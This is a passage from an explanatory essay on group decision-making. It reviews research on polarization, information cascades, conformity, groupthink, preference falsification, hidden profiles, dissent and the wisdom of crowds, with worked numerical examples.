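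The evidence against polarization is weaker than it looks from the raw scores, although the opponents clearly did not become more hostile. The opponents moderated a good deal, but opponents in a control group, who only filled in surveys, also rose by 0.49, so the day's discussion may account for only about 0.2 points of the initial change. The supporters who talked among themselves rose only slightly, but supporters in the control group fell by 0.51. Relative to the control group, then, the supporters polarized more than their small rise suggests.

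Lindell and colleagues also found that people whose views polarized and people whose views became more moderate had similar social backgrounds, thinking styles and emotional profiles. The researchers dispute the common assumption that moderation is a good outcome of deliberation and polarization a suspicious one.

Rules of discussion seem to affect whether like-minded groups become more extreme. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund divided people by their attitude to a linguistic minority and randomly assigned like-minded groups to talk freely or to follow deliberative norms. Only the groups that talked freely polarized. The random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison between two separate experiments.

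In *How College Students Can Depolarize*, Khan and Siu studied 541 current and former college students, most of them liberal, who deliberated online in 2021. Participants read arguments for and against twelve proposals, questioned experts, and talked in small groups. Software moderated the groups by queuing speakers, limiting each turn to 45 seconds and prompting quiet members. Average support moved towards the middle on seven proposals, and three of those shifts were statistically significant. All four economic proposals, including a $15 minimum wage and a universal basic income, lost support, while opinion on some voting reforms became more extreme. In groups with no conservatives, views on the economic proposals also mostly stayed stable or moderated.

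Khan and Siu treat this as a challenge to the claim that like-minded groups always polarize, but Sunstein had already allowed for exceptions. Seven out of twelve is also about what one would expect if opinion on each proposal had moved at random. Their finding that 91% of the students moderated on at least one proposal is weak evidence of moderation, because most people would do so given twelve chances. The results are still hard to reconcile with a strong general tendency towards extremes.

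In *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) had 216 people, mostly students, each divide ten points worth 50 cents apiece between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Participants decided alone, then in groups of three after an anonymous online chat, then alone again. The table shows how many points members of the like-minded groups kept, or voted to keep, on average.

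| | Alone before | In the group | Alone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish groups | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Generous groups | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |

The selfish groups moved sharply towards an equal split, while the small change in the generous groups was not statistically significant. The selfish groups had less than a point of room to become more extreme, so they were unlikely to polarize much. Still, their movement towards fairness was not just regression to the mean, because regression to the mean would have lasted into the final round.

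Once people were alone again, they largely returned to their earlier choices. Jachimowicz and Puppe conclude that people had moderated their choices in front of others to follow a norm of fairness, not because they had been persuaded. Their values stayed about the same. In Colorado, by contrast, people's private answers also became more extreme. So we can't tell whether a group has learned anything just from whether it moderated or polarized.

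These experiments differ from the one in Colorado in several ways at once.

| | Moderator | Balanced briefing | Joint decision | Real stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | No | No | Yes | No |
| Finland, immigration | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| American students | Automated | Yes | No | No |
| Money for refugees | No | No | Binding vote | Yes |

A briefing introduces arguments that the members would not have raised themselves, and a moderator makes it harder for confident people to dominate. Members also have less reason to conform if they don't have to agree on a decision. But Jachimowicz and Puppe used neither a moderator nor a briefing, and their groups did have to decide. Their result may instead be due to an obvious standard of fairness, since an equal split is easy to propose and awkward to oppose, but few political questions have such a standard.

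The voting rule made little difference overall, although selfish groups voted to keep 6.8 points when they had to be unanimous and 7.6 when the median vote decided. Unanimity seems to have favoured fairness here, whereas Sunstein had suggested that it might favour the most extreme members, because they are often the least willing to give way.

All these groups consisted mainly of strangers who met for a few minutes or hours. Members of a political party or religious sect meet for years and usually like one another, and Sunstein says that mutual liking makes polarization more likely. Members who dislike the group's direction may also leave, and Sunstein notes in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) that their exit strengthens the trend. In 1999 he knew of no study that had followed the same groups through repeated discussions, so the short experiments may well understate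 polarization in lasting groups.

### What enclaves are good for

Despite these dangers, Sunstein argues in *Going to Extremes* that like-minded groups are worth keeping because they let people develop positions that would be silenced in a general debate. His example is views that women in China rarely expressed in larger groups with many men present, but that now play a large part in Chinese society. Women, African Americans and religious conservatives in Western countries sometimes silence themselves too, which deprives the public of information it needs. Gronlund, Herne and Strandberg likewise note that people with little power may find it easier to work out what they need among others in the same position.

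The more extreme view is not always worse. Sunstein thinks that group polarization probably helped the movement against slavery, and that moderates who talk only to one another can become just as entrenched in their moderation.

An enclave can therefore preserve a value for society while narrowing its own members' outlook. The benefit to others depends on members continuing to talk to outsiders. If the group cuts itself off, its members can dismiss whatever outsiders say, and outsiders never hear the group's case. The problem gets worse when members leave, because those who leave are often the ones who could have explained each side to the other.

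## How can a group agree on something many of its members doubt?

When discussion moves a like-minded group to a stronger view, its members usually believe it. But a group can also agree on something while many of its members doubt it or know facts that count against it. Some say nothing because they assume the others know better. Others fear what would happen if they spoke, or don't realise that the rest of the group lacks their information. A show of hands looks the same in all these cases, but the remedies and the danger to the group's values differ.

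### Copying people who seem to know

An information cascade is a sequence in which people rationally copy earlier choices and so stop revealing what they know. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates the idea with 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Common knowledge slightly favours A. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip, and 99 of the tips favour B. But the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person can infer that tip, which cancels out her own, so she falls back on common knowledge and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. He is left with the first person's tip and his own, which cancel out, so he goes to A too, as does everyone after him. All 100 people end up in A, although their tips taken together leave almost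 no doubt that B is better.

In Banerjee's model, people choose a point on a line and gain only if it is exactly the right one. This gives them a reason to copy an earlier choice exactly, since a point slightly closer to their own view would probably gain them nothing.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch), also published in 1992, made it possible to calculate how often a cascade goes wrong. In its model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, and sees what earlier people chose but not their signals. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

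Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time. The first person follows her signal. The second makes the same choice if his signal agrees with hers, and tosses a coin if it doesn't.

| First two choices | Probability | What the third person does |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 59.5% | Copies them |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 19.5% | Copies them |
| One right, one wrong | 21% | Follows her own signal |

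The third person copies two matching choices even if her own signal points the other way. If the first two people adopted, the first choice multiplies the odds in favour of adopting by 0.7/0.3. The second multiplies them by only 0.85/0.65, because that person may have tossed a coin. This brings the odds to about 3.05 to 1, a probability of 75%. A contrary signal would lower them to 1.31 to 1, or 57%, so she still adopts. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted whatever her signal, so he also starts from 75%, as does everyone after him.

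If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the next two people. Cascades are therefore wrong in 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595) of cases, or about 25%, however many people follow. They also start quickly. Each pair has a 0.21 chance of making different choices, so the chance that ten people will choose without starting a cascade is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%.

In a wrong cascade, about 70% of the followers have a private signal that would have led them to choose differently on its own. None of them is afraid of the others or wants to fit in. If 101 people instead reported their signals independently and the majority decided, the group would be wrong about once in 77,000 votes. Watching one another's choices raises people's accuracy only from 70% to 75%.

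A slightly better-informed leader can make a group less accurate. If the first person's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second person always copies the first, and so does everyone after that. The group is then right only 71% of the time, because it relies on one person's evidence when it would otherwise have used slightly more.

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held two dark and one light. The experimenters chose an urn at random. Each participant in turn privately saw one ball drawn from it, then announced a guess about which urn it was, and earned money for being right. Cascades formed in roughly 70% of the rounds in which earlier guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

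Cascades are harder to identify outside the laboratory, where people may copy one another for several reasons. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), mentions patients who refused good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. It also describes an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, who set up separate online music markets where people could see what others had downloaded. A song's popularity in one market was a poor predictor of its popularity in another. Early listeners seem to have strongly influenced later ones, though people may also enjoy hearing what others are hearing.

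### What breaks a cascade?

A cascade may involve millions of people but rest on the evidence of two, so in theory a little new evidence can break it. Suppose a public body releases evidence against the popular choice that is as reliable as one person's signal. This lowers the odds from 3.05 to 1.31, so the next person's own signal can tip the balance, and others can again learn from her choice. In the original paper's example, signals are right 75% of the time. After 1,000 people have chosen with no public information, the group is in the right cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

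Someone who knows more than the people before her can also break a cascade, because she has better reason to trust her own evidence. A cascade can also break when people suspect that circumstances have changed, even if they haven't. Speaking order matters too. In the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, the most junior judges voted first so that they couldn't defer to their seniors, and some courts in the US Navy still follow a similar order.

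Overconfidence can help in the same way. Suppose the second person in the sequence trusts his own signal slightly too much, and the others know this. When his signal conflicts with the first person's choice, he follows his signal instead of tossing a coin, so the third person learns both signals. In the example with signals that are right 70% of the time, his overconfidence raises the chance of a correct cascade from 75% to about 81%, even though he is no better informed than anyone else.

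People can also reveal more if they can answer with more than yes or no. In most models where they can choose any point on a scale, each choice reflects at least a little of their private evidence, so no cascade starts. But adding a single middle option may do harm. Suppose the truth is either 0 or 1 and people lose the square of their distance from it. Someone who is 70% sure of 1 expects to lose 0.3 by choosing 1 but only 0.25 by choosing one half. The first person therefore chooses the middle whatever her private evidence, and so does everyone else, which means a committee whose members all say they are undecided may hold quite a lot of evidence.

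Real cascades seem to be harder to break than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment, *Fragility of information cascades*, some participants received better information than others and should have broken a cascade whenever their information contradicted it, but they did so only a third of the time. Less informed participants also became more likely to follow as the number of identical guesses grew, although the later guesses added no evidence. They seem to have mistaken each follower's guess for independent evidence. If people behave this way in ordinary life, a long-standing consensus may resist new evidence even when nobody enforces it.

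### Going along in public

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who judged alone almost never got it wrong. The other participants each sat with a group of Asch's confederates, who on most rounds all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. On those rounds, these participants gave the wrong answer about a third of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

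When participants could write their answers down privately, they went along with the group much less often, so people did not believe many of the answers they gave aloud. Asch's interviews suggest that some participants had begun to doubt their own eyesight, as people in a cascade doubt their own evidence, while others knew the majority was wrong but didn't want to stand out. Colleagues or neighbours have more to lose than Asch's participants, who had little at stake and would probably never see the others again.

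People can mislead a group without saying anything false. *Group decision making*, a set of course notes by Collins, mentions a study of more than 500 mock jury trials in which the researchers never saw a juror offer information against the verdict that juror preferred.

Another psychologist, Irving Janis, used the term "groupthink" for the way cohesive groups suppress doubt to stay united. In his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*, he used it to explain failures of American policy such as the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the Vietnam War and the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Before that invasion, Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, objected in private memoranda but said little in the key meetings, and he later reproached himself for it. Janis contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy consulted many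 of the same people but stayed away from some meetings, invited outside experts and had advisers work in separate groups.

Janis thought groupthink was most likely in a close-knit group with little outside contact, no settled method of comparing alternatives and a leader who promoted a favourite plan. Stress made it worse, especially when members saw little hope of finding anything better than the leader's plan. Such a group would feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings and take silence for agreement. Members would pressure anyone who objected, and some would shield the leader from bad news.

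Researchers have found limited support for Janis's theory as a whole. He chose his main cases knowing that they had ended badly, and suppressed doubts are easy to find after a failure. Successful groups may have suppressed just as many. James Esser reviewed 25 years of research in 1998 and found little evidence that cohesion is as central as Janis claimed, but more evidence that a leader who promotes a particular option limits discussion. Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis reviewed the literature in the same year, also found mixed results, and noted that researchers had seldom tested the whole model. This is partly because a single experiment can hardly include all of its many conditions and symptoms.

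In 2005, Robert Baron agreed that the conditions Janis listed were not necessary, but argued that this was because the symptoms of groupthink are so common. People censor themselves and overestimate how far others agree even in temporary groups with no special bond and no crisis. If Baron is right, a group can't assume it is safe just because its members aren't close, and studies that compare groups with and without the conditions may find little difference because members of both keep their doubts to themselves.

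### When a whole society hides its doubts

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. His 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* applies the idea to whole societies, including communist Eastern Europe, where many people publicly supported governments they privately disliked.

A society of this kind can look stable and then change abruptly. Suppose ten people all privately oppose a law. The first will say so whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak only if at least two others already have, the fourth only if three have, the fifth only if four have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first person speaks out and nobody joins in, so anyone counting public opinions would conclude that nine of the ten support the law. If the second person becomes a little braver and needs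 only one other opponent, she speaks too. That is enough for the third to speak, then the fourth, and soon all ten have spoken, although nobody's view of the law has changed.

This resembles the collapse of an information cascade, but the causes are different. People in a cascade don't know that the evidence behind it is thin, so publishing more evidence may correct them. People who are hiding their preferences may already know everything relevant about the law. They need to learn what others think, or a safe way to say what they think, such as a secret ballot. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues add that penalties for deviance usually make conformity stronger as more people conform. A small change brings down that conformity only in special cases, such as the ten people here.

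Hidden preferences are not always worth revealing. In the experiment on giving money to refugees, selfish people chose fairer divisions when voting in a group than when deciding alone. A racist who keeps quiet because the neighbours would be appalled is also falsifying a preference, and the neighbours may be better off as a result.

A lasting gap between what people say and what they believe can narrow a group's values. Kuran argued that people who hide an opinion also stop giving the reasons for it, so those reasons gradually disappear from public discussion. The first generation knows the case against the official view but doesn't make it. Later generations may never hear that case, and so may support the official view sincerely. A private survey would have detected doubts early on, but a later one would find agreement.

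### Facts that stay with the people who know them

Group members who want the right answer and feel free to speak may still fail to tell one another what they need to know. A hidden profile is a task whose best answer members can find only by pooling facts that each holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example in which three people choose between A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally important.

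| | First person | Second person | Third person | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts for A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 6, 7 | 7 facts |
| Facts for B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 facts |

Each person knows three facts for A and four for B, and so prefers B. They would vote unanimously for B, which is the wrong choice. Most of the facts for A are known to only one person, so they are less likely to come up in discussion. If each person independently had an even chance of mentioning any fact they knew, a fact known to all three would have an 87.5% chance of coming up, compared with 50% for a fact known to only one.

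Stasser and Titus gave students descriptions of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight attractive qualities and the other two had four each. Some groups of four received all the information. In the others, each member learned only two of A's attractive qualities, but the four members together had all eight. Everyone knew that other members might have information they lacked.

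Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, but only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information did. Discussion did not correct members' first impressions. In one version, where each member's facts favoured B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. Members also remembered more of the winner's good points after talking than before, although most had known these from the start.

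A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind. It found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the meta-analysis also found that groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the facts known to only one member, with a correlation of 0.56. The share of discussion spent on such facts was more weakly correlated with decision quality, at 0.25. Mentioning each of these facts once therefore seems more important than discussing them at length.

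But sharing all the facts may not be enough. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and her colleagues that almost half of groups would fail even if they exchanged everything, because people judge new facts by what they already prefer. Announcing preferences early does further harm. In one experiment, 40% of groups solved the problem when they had to exchange facts before saying whom they preferred, compared with 7% of those that stated preferences first. Many committees begin by asking where everyone stands, which may make them more likely to fail.

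### Which of these problems arise with values?

Information cascades depend on the idea that the same answer is right for everyone. If two restaurants serve the same sort of diner, a stranger's choice between them is evidence about which one I would like. But if a hundred people put their careers before caring for their parents, I may learn only what those hundred people care about. The more people's ultimate values differ, the less reason they have to copy one another's choices.

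A cascade can affect values indirectly. People who agree that they want a happy life may be unsure whether a religious community or a high-paying career would provide one, and may take the popularity of either as evidence that it would. Someone who thinks there are moral truths may also defer to people who seem to be better judges of them. Such copying is part of a cascade only if the person would not have copied the others had she known that they had no better evidence than she did.

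The 1992 paper on cascades uses changing attitudes to unmarried couples living together as an example of how fragile conformity can be. The practice was scandalous in the United States in the 1950s and hardly attracted notice by the 1980s. The change may be partly a cascade, but people can lose friends, jobs and homes when others disapprove of them, so preference falsification seems at least as good an explanation. Some people may also have changed their values after getting to know couples who lived this way.

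Another example in the same paper shows how hard it can be to separate evidence from values. Between 1945 and 1947, the share of growers in a New Mexico village who planted a new hybrid corn rose from zero to 60%. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old corn, but two years later only 3% planted it, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that this may have been a mistaken cascade that corrected itself. But the growers were right about the yield. They did not yet know how much they would mind the taste, and they could still go back to the old corn when they found out.

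Research on hidden profiles applies only partly to decisions about values. Stasser and Titus could say that A was the best candidate because other students had already rated which qualities were desirable. A group deciding between liberty and security has no such ratings, and its members could know the same facts and still disagree. Shared values don't guarantee a good decision either. In an experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, researchers gave members the same preferences and paid them according to the result, but most groups still chose the worse option.

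Even when there is no best answer to find, people can fail to pool their knowledge of what a value means in practice. The staff of a care home, for example, might discuss whether to lock the doors at night. They all know that residents might wander into the road. One has heard a resident compare the place to a prison, another has seen a couple stop visiting each other's rooms, and a third knows that someone used to enjoy the garden before dawn. Each may think her example too minor to mention, and the group may choose safety without noticing how much of the residents' freedom it has given up.

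Groups may be especially careless about this when they think a question is a matter of opinion. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve it, while others believed they could only judge which suspect was most likely guilty. When members held different clues, the groups that believed they could solve the mystery were more likely to identify the culprit. People who regard values as mere preferences may likewise see little point in asking what others know.

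Preference falsification requires only that people have a view and expect to suffer for expressing it. It can happen without a correct answer or any private evidence, so it applies to values as much as to anything else, and perhaps more, because people often punish a wrong value more severely than a wrong estimate. It is therefore the clearest way a group can appear to share values that its members doubt. It is also the easiest to detect with an anonymous ballot, at least before the doubts disappear. An anonymous ballot wouldn't expose a cascade or a hidden profile, because the members would sincerely give the same answer in private. To find those, someone has to ask what each person knew or thought before hearing from the others.

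### Appointed and sincere dissenters

An old remedy for suppressed doubt is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan regardless of their own opinion. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better decisions than people who received expert advice with no opposing case. The role also protects whoever plays it from accusations of disloyalty.

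The benefits are less certain in groups with hidden profiles. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon in which devil's advocacy improved decisions but caused more personal friction. In another experiment, by Greitemeyer and colleagues, three members each had to argue for a different candidate. They mentioned more of the facts that only one of them knew, but chose no better than groups that talked freely.

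In studies published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Sincere dissenters prompted others to think of more solutions and more original ones. Devil's advocates could even lead people to produce more arguments for the view they already held. People who know that an objection is part of a procedure can answer it as an exercise and then feel that they have considered the other side.

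This difference makes sense if the problem is hidden doubt. A sincere dissenter gives the others an argument and shows them that the group is not unanimous. Among the ten people who oppose a law, one more sincere opponent can be enough to get the rest to object openly, but an appointed one doesn't count towards anyone's threshold. Asch's experiments support this, because the dissenter was acting but the participants didn't know it. When one confederate gave the right answer, participants' errors fell to about a quarter of their former level. Errors also fell sharply when the confederate gave an answer even more wrong than the majority's.

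Nobody can order sincere dissent, so a group can only make it more likely, for instance by including people who are known to disagree, collecting views privately before the discussion, or having the leader speak last. Mixing opinions may not be enough. Stasser and Titus found that groups did no better when their information divided them between the two weaker candidates. Seven groups with divided information chose the strongest candidate, A, and all seven had started with at least two members who preferred A. People may need an ally who also supports the neglected option, not just an argument about the popular ones.

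A group can also ask all its members to find fault with a decision. Nicholson and colleagues had groups imagine that the decision they had just made had turned out badly, and then explain why. In a hiring task with a hidden profile, the exercise improved both information sharing and decisions. It offers some of the safety of devil's advocacy, because members can voice real doubts without first declaring themselves opponents, and it involves less pretence.

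Most of these experiments measured success by whether the group found the best candidate or solution. In a discussion of values, it may matter more how many serious alternatives people thought of and whether anyone was still willing to defend them. Nemeth's finding that a sincere dissenter can widen the range of ideas others consider, even when the dissenter is wrong, is encouraging. The results are weaker evidence about whether people will keep defending those alternatives, since a person who dissents for an hour in a laboratory doesn't have to go on living with the group afterwards.

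## Does discussion make a crowd wiser or only more alike?

A group wastes much of what its members know when they keep their doubts and private facts to themselves. One way to avoid this is to combine people's separate judgments without letting them talk. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at a livestock fair in Plymouth, where visitors had guessed how much an ox would weigh after butchering. The median of nearly 800 guesses was within 1% of the true weight.

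This is the classic example of the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the average of many independent judgments is often better than most of the individual ones. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, researchers collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people. The crowd did better than its average member overall, but its advantage varied a lot from question to question. It was also more consistent than individuals, so its advantage was largest when the researchers scored whole sets of questions.

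### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to trust combined judgments. Suppose people vote between a right answer and a wrong one. If each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the opposite happens.

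| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

A prejudice that most people share can therefore make a large group worse than a small one. The theorem also assumes that people vote independently. Suppose 101 voters each follow one of three commentators, who have roughly equal followings and are each independently right 60% of the time. The majority is then right only about 65% of the time, because the result depends on only three judgments. Similarly, in an information cascade, many people deciding in turn may all rely on the evidence of the first two.

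### When the members improve and the crowd does not

Scott Page, a social scientist, uses the name "diversity prediction theorem" for a similar result about numerical guesses:

squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the members − variance of their guesses.

Suppose three people guess a quantity whose true value is 100, then talk and guess again. Variance here is the average squared distance of their guesses from the mean guess, so we divide by three, not two.

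| | Guesses | Average guess | Members' average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 80, 90, 130 | 100 | 467 | 467 | 0 |
| After talking | 108, 110, 112 | 110 | 103 | 3 | 100 |

At first their errors are 20, 10 and 30, but these cancel out, so the average is exactly right. Afterwards the first person is off by 8, the second still by 10, and the third by 12. Nobody has moved further from the truth, yet the average is now wrong by 10.

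The theorem follows from algebra. Each person's error is the error of the average estimate plus the difference between that person's estimate and the average. If one squares these sums and takes their mean, the cross terms cancel because the differences add up to zero.

Diversity helps when it means that people err in opposite directions, which does not imply that a group should be as varied as possible. A fourth guess of 500 would greatly increase the variance in the example, but it would also move the average from 100 to 200. Three people who all guess 100 would be exactly right without any diversity.

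Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, applied the theorem to changes over time. The change in the members' average squared error equals the change in the crowd's squared error plus the change in variance. In the example, that is −364 = 100 − 464. They reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, each with one group answering one question. Variance fell in 90% of them. People who revised their guesses usually became more accurate, often even when the crowd's average got worse. But in groups where everyone could see only one central person's answers, members were about as likely to lose accuracy as to gain it when the average got worse. Even the most accurate quarter of people, judged by their answers to other questions, tended to benefit from hearing others.

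Whether communication helps depends partly on whether individual judgments or their average need to be accurate. A doctor who consults colleagues before treating a patient wants to improve her own judgment. A government that averages twelve experts' forecasts needs the average to be right, and it may do better to collect the forecasts before the experts talk to one another.

### Seeing other people's answers

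*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the experiment that did most to make researchers suspicious of social influence, although it involved no discussion. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered every question five times, and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's individual estimates on another two, and nothing on the rest.

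When students saw what others thought, their estimates became much more alike, but the crowd's error hardly fell. The estimates also shifted so that the true value lay closer to the edge of their range than to the middle, and an outsider might have mistaken close agreement on a wrong number for expertise. The students also became more confident.

The results are less bleak than the paper's title suggests. The crowd's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average, though this was partly luck. When students estimated how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, most first guessed below the true figure of 198, but a few enormous guesses raised the average to 838. Seeing averages like that pulled people up towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the crowd by its geometric mean, in this case 174, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives huge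 ones less weight. Since variance fell while the crowd's error did not rise, the diversity prediction theorem implies that individual students became more accurate on average, measured on the same logarithmic scale. Some of their extra confidence was therefore justified, but much of the benefit of asking twelve people instead of one was lost.

### Who moves the average

A model published by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974 helps explain when social influence improves the crowd's answer. Each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's, using the same weights every time. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, the group generally ends up agreeing on a weighted average of the first guesses, in which each person's weight measures their influence.

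If everyone in a discussion has equal influence, the crowd's average guess stays where it started. Unequal influence can shift it. For example, if three people guess 80, 90 and 130, their average is 100, but discussion would move it to 110 if the first person had 20% of the influence, the second 25% and the third 55%.

People can gain influence by persuading others or by not listening to them. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 120 and 150. Each person then moves their guess halfway towards the average of the other two, unless they refuse to change it.

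| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guesses | 90 | 120 | 150 | 120 |
| Everyone moves halfway | 112.5 | 120 | 127.5 | 120 |
| A refuses to move | 90 | 120 | 127.5 | 112.5 |
| C refuses to move | 112.5 | 120 | 150 | 127.5 |

A's stubbornness helps the crowd because A is the most accurate, while C's does harm.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested this with online groups of 40. People estimated things like the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar, then revised their answers twice. In 13 decentralised groups, each person saw the average estimate of four others. In 13 centralised groups, one person was connected to all the rest, who saw only that person's estimates. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The table gives the error in the average estimate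 for each kind of group, in standard deviations of people's first estimates.

| | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Centralised, central person on the same side of the average as the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The gain in the decentralised groups was small, but it appeared in 12 of the 13. It arose because people with more accurate first estimates tended to revise them less, as A does in the example. In the centralised groups, the result depended on whether the central person happened to move the others toward the correct answer. A group could not solve this by choosing a central person with a good record, because people who were accurate on one question were hardly more likely to be accurate on the next.

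Lorenz's groups were decentralised too, and their error also fell slightly. With only 24 group answers in each condition, that experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation, the concentration of influence in a few people, the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that centralised influence tended to help when first guesses included a few that were far too high, but did harm when guesses were more evenly spread. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 90 and one guesses 1,000. The average is 181. If one randomly chosen person gets half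 of the influence and the others share the rest equally, there is a nine in ten chance that the average falls to about 141.

### The Delphi method and free discussion

Some people talk more than others, so influence is usually somewhat centralised even in a committee of equals. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for consulting experts, is meant to prevent this. The experts answer separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends them a summary of the answers, often including reasons, and they revise their own, usually over several rounds. Each expert can learn from the others without knowing who is senior or having to listen to whoever talks most.

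Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, compared a simplified version of Delphi with free discussion. They divided 4,000 people into 200 groups of 20. Half the groups talked in an online chat room for three minutes. In the other half, members saw one another's estimates over several rounds. Neither method clearly improved the crowd's average overall. The average became more accurate in 54% of the discussions and 45% of the numerical exchanges, and both results could easily be due to chance.

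Discussion had less predictable effects than numerical exchange. When most people's first guesses lay on the same side of the average as the truth, discussion made the average more accurate in 69% of groups, compared with 40% otherwise. The first guesses made little difference to whether numerical exchange helped. Becker and colleagues also found that discussion was more likely to help when the most talkative member's first guess was on the same side of the average as the truth. Talkative people influenced the group but were barely more accurate than anyone else.

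A group seldom knows whether the truth lies above or below its average, so it can't tell in advance whether discussion will help. This is a modest argument for Delphi. In earlier experiments that Becker and colleagues reanalysed, exchanging numbers had improved the average in 61% of trials, and it isn't clear why the new result was worse. These experiments also left out the reasons that experts can share in a full Delphi process, which may be its most useful part.

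### Many small discussions

The best evidence that sharing reasons helps comes from an experiment at a public event in Buenos Aires. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first wrote down their own answers. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight again on their own.

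The average of just four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Having a second try did not explain this, because the average improved by less than 3% on the questions that groups had not discussed. Simple rules for combining numbers, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, did not explain it either, because the groups did better than all seven rules that Navajas and colleagues tried. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement, rating it 7.7 out of 10 on average. People may overstate how reasonably they reached a decision, but these ratings fit the other evidence.

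A single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five separate first answers. The advantage appeared only when the researchers combined the answers of several groups. Discussion made people within each group more alike but increased the differences between groups. Different groups therefore made different errors, which partly cancelled out. For the same reason, averaging the final answers of people from different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of answers from fewer groups. The average from just five people, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the whole audience's first answers.

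This suggests that a group might start with private judgments, then hold discussions in separate small groups, and only then combine the answers. The middle step has the strongest support. If the whole audience had held one discussion, a persuasive mistake could have spread to everyone. Everyone in the experiment wrote down an answer first, so it did not test whether doing so helps. The case for that step rests more on the risk of a cascade. Writing an answer down is also different from announcing it, and announcing answers made groups less likely to solve hidden profiles.

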